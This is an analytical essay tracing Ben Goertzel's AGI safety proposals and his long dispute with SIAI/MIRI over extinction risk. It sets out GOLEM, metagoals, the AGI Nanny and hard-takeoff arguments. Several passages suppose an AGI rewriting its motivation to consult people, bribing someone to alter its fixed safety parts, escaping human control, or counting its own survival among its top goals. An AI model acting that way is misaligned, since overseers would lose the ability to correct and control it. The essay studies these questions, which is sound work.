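By 2012 Goertzel and Pitt preferred the name Coherent Blended Volition, because readers had taken "aggregated" to mean a plain average. They wanted a blend that kept the essentials of each view, and everyone had to agree that it included enough of their own. People would do the blending over the internet. The link to the global brain was partly for this purpose, and it would also let many people coach an AGI's game characters at once.

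Their models for the discussion included a wiki where the New Zealand police had let the public help draft a law, and a method used in South Africa at the end of apartheid, in which opponents explored possible futures together in detail. They admitted that tweets and YouTube comments were no substitute for these methods. They also suggested that an AGI might moderate the discussion. This is awkward because the discussion is supposed to decide what AGIs should value.

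Goertzel was more optimistic by 2015. In *Getting Human-Like Values into Advanced OpenCog AGIs*, he applied two theses to OpenCog. The value learning thesis is that an AGI with a suitable design and upbringing will pick up broadly human values. The value evolution thesis is that those values will keep changing as the AGI outgrows humans, in roughly the same direction as the values of people who enhanced or uploaded their own minds would.

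His provisional list of top goals was joy, growth, choice, continuity, novelty, human fulfilment, people's pleasure in the AGI itself, and its own survival. He would state most of them in ordinary language and tell the system not to obsess over the wording. He expected it to develop roughly its teachers' values, without the inconsistencies. For instance, people care far more about a starving child in front of them than about one on another continent, and he saw no reason for a consistent reasoner to do so. He thought modern culture would generally win where it conflicts with older instincts such as tribalism.

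Goertzel noticed that these were essentially his own values. He had also chosen the goals, so the prediction is weak evidence that an AGI would arrive at such values independently. He admitted that people who prefer older values would be less happy with the result. That is hard to reconcile with the blend he and Pitt had wanted, in which everybody would find enough of their own view.

He also described how a goal can fail without anyone changing it. If novelty takes too much computation to calculate exactly, the system will use an approximation. A bad one could lead it to believe that it was finding novelty when it wasn't, and that improving the approximation would yield nothing new. The same could happen with the goal of making people fulfilled. Reserving a fixed amount of effort for improvements would not fully solve this, he wrote, because the flawed subgoals would still affect how the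 system made those improvements.

### Keeping goals through self-improvement

The mid-2009 Brainwave post about a friend's question on SIAI discussed whether an AI can stay friendly while it keeps improving itself. The feed on Open Hub doesn't give the author's name or the answer.

Goertzel and Pitt proposed to keep the early stages of self-improvement slow. An AGI would have a built-in motivation to consult people and other AGIs about changes to itself, and they accepted that this might slow it down somewhat. (They noted that this is almost the opposite of "AI boxing", confining an AGI and limiting its contact with the world.) But a system that can rewrite its own code might also rewrite the motivation to consult.

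A community of AGIs could correct a member that went wrong. The members would need to understand each other's thoughts, so OpenCog's design included Psynese, a way of translating one system's ideas into another's terms. Nobody had implemented it by 2012. Goertzel and Pitt also conceded that, unless the other members could respond in time, a community would not protect against a hard takeoff, in which one member rapidly became far more intelligent while its ethics changed.

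Goertzel's more technical idea was to design a system that would keep its goals while improving itself, a property he called steadfastness. He sketched the design in *Chinese Parent Theorem*, named after a Chinese friend's remark that such a system needed a traditional Chinese parent to watch it and nag it about its original goals. *GOLEM* (Goertzel, 2014) presented a later version in an academic journal.

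GOLEM wraps around another AGI system, such as OpenCog. The "parent" is a goal evaluator, which scores possible future worlds by how well they fulfil the goal. A predictor estimates how likely a program is to bring about each of these worlds, and a searcher looks for the program P with the highest expected score:

expected score of P = Σ Pr(W | P) × G(W)

Here W is a possible world, Pr(W | P) is the chance that P leads to it, and G(W) is its score from the goal evaluator. A program with a 70% chance of leading to a world that scores 0.9 and a 30% chance of leading to one that scores 0.1 has an expected score of 0.66. The system would choose it over a program certain to score 0.6.

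The winning program controls the system until the searcher finds a better one. The system can also replace its predictor and searcher, but a fixed tester first checks how well a new predictor would have forecast the system's past. Because the goal includes preserving this arrangement, a program that would dismantle it should score badly.

In 2010 Goertzel thought he could probably prove that the arrangement would last if the goal evaluator worked and nobody tampered with the hardware. He got partway through a proof and put it aside, and the 2014 article offers only "an informal but careful argument". He acknowledged that the goal evaluator was the weak point. Something has to update the goal as the world changes without losing its spirit, and he suspected that this was the really hard problem. The evaluator could use Coherent Aggregated Volition, but then the AGI's influence on people would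 gradually change the wishes meant to guide it.

GOLEM could also need too much computing power. It has to search for good programs and forecast what each one would do, and there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible programs that are only 100 bits long. When a reader asked how the design related to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile, Goertzel called the Gödel machine "obviously infeasible". He said that his own design could be just as rigorous and infeasible, or could use heuristic searches, which settle for good programs without checking them all. But it was unclear how much he would have to assume about those searches to prove anything interesting. The version that is feasible to run therefore has the weaker case for safety. Goertzel did not estimate how much computing either version would need.

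*The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) postpones GOLEM until after the possibly harder job of making AIs below human level ethical. By 2024 Goertzel had also turned against GOLEM's fixed parts and against relying on a community of AGIs. In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024), he wrote that neither fixed components nor AIs watching over each other would be viable at or above human level. He argued that the changeable parts of a system will often find ways around the fixed ones, and that an AGI could ask or bribe someone to alter the fixed parts. AIs that watch each other, he argued, help only if they have the right motives to begin with.

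He now proposed "metagoals", which govern how a system's other goals may change. Some are meant to keep those goals steady, and others to let them change slowly. The mathematics draws on the contraction mapping theorem. Suppose a process F always brings any two points closer together, so that d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c × d(x, y), where d is distance and c is a constant below 1. Repeating F then leads to a single point that F leaves unchanged. If F is one round of self-modification and c is 0.5, ten rounds leave less than a thousandth of the original distance to that point.

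Goertzel applied this to probabilities over the states an AGI might be in, but only sketched the proofs. The theorem can show that an AGI's goals will stabilize, but not that they will end up near the ones its programmers chose, because it gives the same end point wherever the process starts.

### Open code and an early start

Goertzel and Pitt thought that open development was probably safer, but they did not claim to have shown it. They distrusted small groups that claim to know what is best for everyone. Outsiders can find flaws in public code, and secrecy is poor protection because a member can defect or somebody can take over the group by force. Terrorists could copy public code, but Goertzel and Pitt argued that much dangerous knowledge is already public and terrorists make little use of it, because few of them have the skill to turn it into working systems. They admitted that nobody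 could measure how much this lack of skill protects us.

Their reply is more convincing for published theory than for a finished AGI. Working code already contains most of the engineering, and a capable AGI could supply skills its new owner lacked. Open code also weakens the other measures, since anyone can copy it and replace the AGI's top goals or remove its motivation to consult people.

The benefits depend on enough outsiders reading the code. In a 2023 statement, Goertzel said that OpenCog had "pretty much failed" to build a large community. He still thought that AGI was less likely to turn out well if a small group controlled it. No one is known to have misused OpenCog, but the software was so far from AGI that it would have been little use to a terrorist.

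Goertzel and Pitt did not expect governments to slow AGI down. They thought that no regulator could draw a clear line between ordinary AI and early AGI, and that once a breakthrough made the value of AGI obvious, some countries would keep developing it whatever the others agreed. A failed ban might leave countries that cared less about safety in the lead.

They also considered an "AGI Nanny", a system at least as intelligent as a person, which would police the world and block more advanced AGI until people understood it well enough. They saw no reason in principle why this wouldn't work. But they didn't know how a Nanny could come to power ethically, and it might behave unpredictably. They imagined one team building a Nanny while another used a copy of the same code to rush toward more advanced AGI.

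Goertzel and Pitt recommended starting "sooner not later." They argued that an early start would keep the pace down, making it compatible with slow, supervised self-improvement despite the apparent conflict. Computers and programming tools keep improving, so the same ideas would take longer to develop in 2012 than in 2022 or 2032, giving ethical theory more time to keep up. If researchers waited, someone who cared less about ethics could use much better tools to build an AGI quickly.

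A late start could lead to a more sudden jump. But an early start may also make AGI arrive sooner, and publishing the code lets less careful people run it later on faster machines. Slow research also doesn't ensure slow self-improvement, because once a system can rewrite itself, its speed will depend on the computers available then, however early the work began.

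## Why did Goertzel reject the Singularity Institute's "scary idea"?

Goertzel's case for an early start would not hold if an AGI without a safety proof were almost certain to kill everyone, as many of SIAI's supporters believed. In autumn 2010, after he described his latest AGI project on his personal blog, a number of them commented that they hoped OpenCog would fail. One wrote that anyone who went ahead without being 100% sure of safety was "committing the Holocaust". Other readers emailed to ask what he thought of the institute's views, and on 29 October he replied with the "scary idea" post on the same blog. IEET, a think tank concerned with the ethics of new technology, also published it.

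Goertzel defined the scary idea as the claim that developing advanced AGI without a provably safe design is "highly likely to lead to an involuntary end for the human race". He accepted that AGI could wipe out humanity in the worst case, but disputed that this was highly likely.

He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had found no clear argument for the claim, so he put one together himself from four premises:

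- *A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not care about humans.* Goertzel found this reasonably plausible but wasn't convinced, since great intelligence might bring empathy with it.
- *Human value is complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values would soon drift away from them.* He doubted this. Human values have always changed and already take many forms, and he thought them fairly robust.
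- *A hard takeoff is fairly likely once AGI reaches a certain level, and people would have little hope of stopping it.* He thought a hard takeoff possible but couldn't estimate the odds. He considered it very unlikely before a system had obviously shown the general intelligence of a very clever person.
- *A hard takeoff from an unproven design would very probably produce an AGI with no respect for people's right to exist.* He had no strong sense of this probability, and expected experiments with early AGIs to show what it depends on.

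His answer on fragile values is the weakest of these. Human values have varied among people with the same kind of brain, which is little evidence of how far a machine's values could stray. One LessWrong reader also objected that drift was less of a worry than the harder problem of getting roughly human values into a machine in the first place, and that most AGI programmers underestimated this problem.

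### From "possible" to "highly likely"

If h is the chance that an unproven AGI has a hard takeoff, and f is the chance that such a takeoff kills everyone, then the risk from hard takeoffs is h × f. The premises about random minds and fragile values are reasons to think f is high.

If h is 0.3 and f is 0.2, the risk is 6%. If they are 0.7 and 0.6, it is 42%. The risk reaches 90%, which is what "highly likely" seems to mean, only when both are close to certain, say 0.95 each. So someone can think every premise is more likely than not and still reject the scary idea. But even a 6% risk of extinction would be appalling, and the formula leaves out slower ways for AGI to go wrong.

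Goertzel has since come much closer to SIAI on h. In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER* (2026), he told Shapira that he expected a massive increase in capability within six to 12 months of the first human-level AGI. He allowed that much time only because the AGI might be cautious about upgrading itself. That leaves f as the main disagreement. When Shapira asked for his overall probability of doom, Goertzel answered "π percent" but said that nobody had a rational way to estimate it.

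### The trouble with proofs

In the 2010 post, Goertzel also gave his early reasons for doubting that anyone could prove an AGI safe. He wrote that a proof about a real computer depends on current physics, and physicists sometimes revise their theories radically. He added that a proof couldn't rule out aliens who are waiting for us to reach an IQ of 333 before they eat us, an idea he considered hardly more outlandish than the scary idea.

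His more technical claim was that any system with high general intelligence and realistic computing power would have to be somewhat unpredictable. He said neuroscience and his own design work suggested this, but he didn't explain why. An unpredictable system can still have provable properties. For example, a programmer can prove that a strong chess program will make only legal moves, even though nobody can foresee every move. For AGI, somebody would first have to define the equivalent of a legal move. Goertzel had a stronger case that this would be difficult, since he argued that people understand their values mostly through empathy and experience.

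None of this is evidence against the scary idea. If AGI without a proof of safety is deadly, and such a proof is impossible, then nobody should build AGI.

Researchers still hoped to guarantee AI safety after SIAI's early work. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., May 2024) sets out a family of approaches to making AI reliably avoid harm. Its co-authors include the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Goertzel responded on Substack on 21 May with a post titled "Provably Safe AGI is Potentially a Very Dangerous Concept".

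### Build first, decide later

In his 2010 post, Goertzel instead proposed building early systems such as artificial toddlers, game characters and robot maids, studying their ethics as well as their thinking, and working out a theory from the results. Humanity would then decide together what to do next, such as building a superhuman AGI, pausing, or setting up an AGI Nanny to police the world.

Goertzel's plan works only if early systems don't take off suddenly. If a toddler-level AI could turn itself into a superintelligence within days, nobody would have time to study it. Goertzel acknowledged that this was why believers in the scary idea couldn't accept his plan, but he answered that he expected the path to a system capable of takeoff to be fairly gradual.

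Readers argued about that expectation in the comments on *What I would like the SIAI to publish*, a LessWrong post by the user XiXiDu replying to Goertzel. One suggested that AGI researchers pictured something like the Manhattan Project, with ample resources for safety, when the breakthrough might resemble the Wright brothers' first flight, with a few people in a basement finding the last missing insight. Others answered that first prototypes usually accomplish little and need years of further work. Another reader noted that aeroplanes, which did develop this way, don't design better aeroplanes, as an AGI might.

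The plan has other gaps. A toddler-like AI that can't hurt anyone may reveal little about how a system that could overpower its teachers would behave. Goertzel also insisted in the same post that humanity would not voluntarily halt technological progress, so it is unclear how humanity could choose the pause he offered as an option.

Goertzel discussed the Nanny with Luke Muehlhauser, SIAI's executive director, in their 2012 dialogue. Muehlhauser and his colleague Anna Salamon had written that building a Nanny would probably require solving the problem of how an AI keeps its goals while it rewrites itself. Goertzel thought that a Nanny could be well above human intelligence without being designed for radical self-modification. Muehlhauser replied with an argument from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro that advanced AIs would want to improve themselves anyway, because this would help them achieve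 their goals. Goertzel thought the argument held only for a population of separate AIs competing for resources.

But even without rivals, a Nanny could do its job better with better software, so it would have a reason to improve itself. Whether it did would depend on its design, and neither man had a design to examine.

### Who has to prove what?

XiXiDu wanted SIAI to publish its reasoning as a formula, so that readers could put in their own estimates and compare AGI with other dangers. The formula was to include the harm from slowing research down and account for the lack of any visible sign that an alien civilisation's AI had ever run amok across the galaxy. One reader replied that there was no data to put into such a formula, and there would be none until AGI had either destroyed us or failed to.

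Goertzel supported the request but predicted that the result would satisfy nobody. In a signed comment under *What I would like the SIAI to publish*, he wrote that the premises were so uncertain that they supported hardly any confident conclusions, including that an unproven AGI would almost certainly be bad for humanity or that it almost certainly wouldn't.

Some readers thought this uncertainty was enough to condemn his project. One calculated that even a 0.1% chance of killing everybody was morally equivalent to killing 6.5 million people. Another pointed out that, by the same arithmetic, a 0.2% chance of saving everybody would make it just as wrong not to build the AGI. A third said this argument didn't hold if extra work could improve the odds.

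The last point turns the dispute into a question about delay. Goertzel had written that people who held back beneficial AGI out of speculative fears were "killing my grandma", since AGI could cure diseases and extend life. About 55 million people died each year at the time, out of a population of just under 7 billion. Even if AGI would have prevented all those deaths, a year's delay would save more lives than it lost if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points, without counting future generations. Whether a year of safety research could reduce the risk that much is as hard to estimate as anything else in the argument.

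The burden of proof therefore depends on the claim. People who say that OpenCog would almost certainly kill everyone need to show it, and they hadn't. But a developer who wants to go ahead also needs a reason to think the risk is acceptable, and uncertainty isn't such a reason. Goertzel made a more practical point when he told Muehlhauser in 2012 that a rough intuition is often enough to start a project, whereas stopping someone else's takes either a watertight argument or a great deal of hysteria.

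### What SIAI admitted

By then Goertzel had been having much the same argument for years. He recalled a 2010 class at Rutgers University in which Salamon, a guest lecturer, told students that a superhuman AGI without an explicit theory of Friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. When he asked why, she said that a mind picked at random would almost never be friendly. He objected that nobody proposed to build a random mind. He planned to give an AGI a friendly-looking goal system and a roughly human-like design, raise it with care, and integrate it into society. By his account, she then argued only that the risk wasn't zero, so it was better to be safe than sorry.

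Goertzel asked SIAI to repudiate the scary idea, present a rigorous argument for it, or admit that it was an intuition. He added that he would stop working on AGI if somebody gave him a rational argument that his work would probably destroy humanity. Muehlhauser said the idea was widely held at the institute but conceded that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it, "at least, not to my satisfaction". He planned to write up whatever he still believed after working through the argument himself.

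The two men also argued about whether a superintelligence could have a goal as stupid as turning every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Muehlhauser thought such a machine would be unlikely to change its goal. Goertzel suspected that no such machine could exist. He reasoned that pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computation, so a real mind would run partly on other processes and would tend to drift away from stupid goals. He called the Mickey Mouse goal "out of sync with the Cosmos" and admitted he had no rigorous argument. This drift would also be a problem for his own plans, because a mind might abandon kind goals in the same way.

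Kaj Sotala, who worked for the institute, gave the most direct answer three weeks later. In his draft *Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default*, Sotala (2012) agreed that Goertzel had "a valid complaint" but argued, without relying on random minds, that even an AGI built and raised as Goertzel proposed would have a very large chance of turning out unfriendly.

The argument is that an AGI's goals depend on concepts such as "happiness" and "harm", which people can't fully define. Examples of human behaviour fit many different definitions, so an AGI without human instincts would probably learn slightly wrong ones, and a powerful AGI could exploit the difference with disastrous results. People couldn't check its concepts directly, and at some point the AGI would be out of their control, so they couldn't correct it.

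One critic asked why a superintelligence told to "make people happy" wouldn't work out what people meant by it. Sotala replied that understanding was not enough, because an AGI is its programming and doesn't interpret it as a set of instructions. People know why evolution made them hungry, but they don't stop feeling hungry when eating no longer serves evolution's purpose. This was a better argument than the one about random minds, though Sotala called the draft informal. The critic then pointed out that Google Maps correctly understands "take me to McDonald's", and Sotala said the institute had kept him too busy with other work to answer.

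### Fifteen years later

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at what was by then MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Goertzel, in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, a Substack post from that October, said that his response had largely the same upshot as his 2010 post. He again accepted that nobody could rule out extinction, and again accused Yudkowsky of leaping from there to near certainty. (In 2010 he had counted the philosopher Nick Bostrom among those who rejected the scary idea. Now he called Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* an "anti-AGI work".)

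He also accused the authors of "treating beneficial AGI as impossible". A commenter objected that this misrepresents the book. Its claim is about a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI, which leaves room for a safe AGI based on much better science. Goertzel shares some of the authors' distrust of current techniques, because he thinks systems trained to predict the next word are a poor basis for a benevolent mind. He could have argued that the book's claim doesn't cover Hyperon, but the authors would probably reply that nobody understands how to make Hyperon safe either.

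Goertzel now responded to the argument about random minds by writing that people would create "mind children", which would start with some version of human values and the purpose of serving at least some humans. The phrase was new to the dispute, but he had already made the point to Salamon. The point does show that figures for random minds are irrelevant, but it doesn't answer Sotala, whose argument was about carefully raised minds.

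### Do smarter minds have better values?

Yudkowsky and Bostrom had argued for the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Goertzel accepted this in theory but thought that in practice certain kinds of minds develop certain kinds of values. Mammals are more intelligent than reptiles and tend to be more compassionate, he wrote. His newest evidence came from language models, which he said already show a similar link to a limited extent. He added that developers can meaningfully influence these models through training, which hints that machines can learn values.

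That last observation supports his hope of teaching an AGI, but it also weakens his argument for the link. If developers can train a model to behave better without making it smarter, they can presumably train it to behave worse. Mammals are also uncertain evidence for the link. They evolved to care for their young, and many live in groups, so their compassion may not come from intelligence at all.

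### Safety in numbers

The 2025 post also presents decentralisation as a safety measure. Goertzel argued that an AGI would be less likely to have narrow, destructive goals if thousands or millions of people helped develop and govern it.

*Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1* (2026) gives the fullest version of Goertzel's argument. He had earlier defended open code, but anyone can copy open code and remove its safeguards. He replies that a copy of Hyperon would lack the original network's shared, constantly updated knowledge, its many cooperating agents and its record of whom to trust. The copy would be a snapshot, while the network would keep improving and stay ahead. He adds that many independent observers could inspect the system's reasoning and respond to attacks, and that no government could pause it by shutting down a few data centres, because it would run on scattered ordinary computers.

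He identified three weak points himself. An attacker might need an advantage in only one field, such as designing a virus, and no network can recall a virus after its release. A determined state might rebuild enough of the network's abilities for itself. Rich participants could take over the network's governance, a problem he called unsolved.

The argument also depends on AGI not needing giant data centres and on the network's AIs starting with decent values. When Shapira pressed Goertzel on the values, he agreed that joining selfish AIs together might not help much and could even create a malevolent collective mind. Goertzel had tried and failed to convince himself that a superintelligence that started out nasty would probably become compassionate.

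Earlier in the debate, Shapira had asked Goertzel what he would do with a dial that could speed up or slow down everyone's AI research. Goertzel said he would double the speed, because he thought his team would reach AGI before the big companies and the Chinese government even if everyone went twice as fast. If he is wrong about who is ahead, doubling the speed would only hasten the outcome he fears, in which people more interested in wealth and power own the first AGI.
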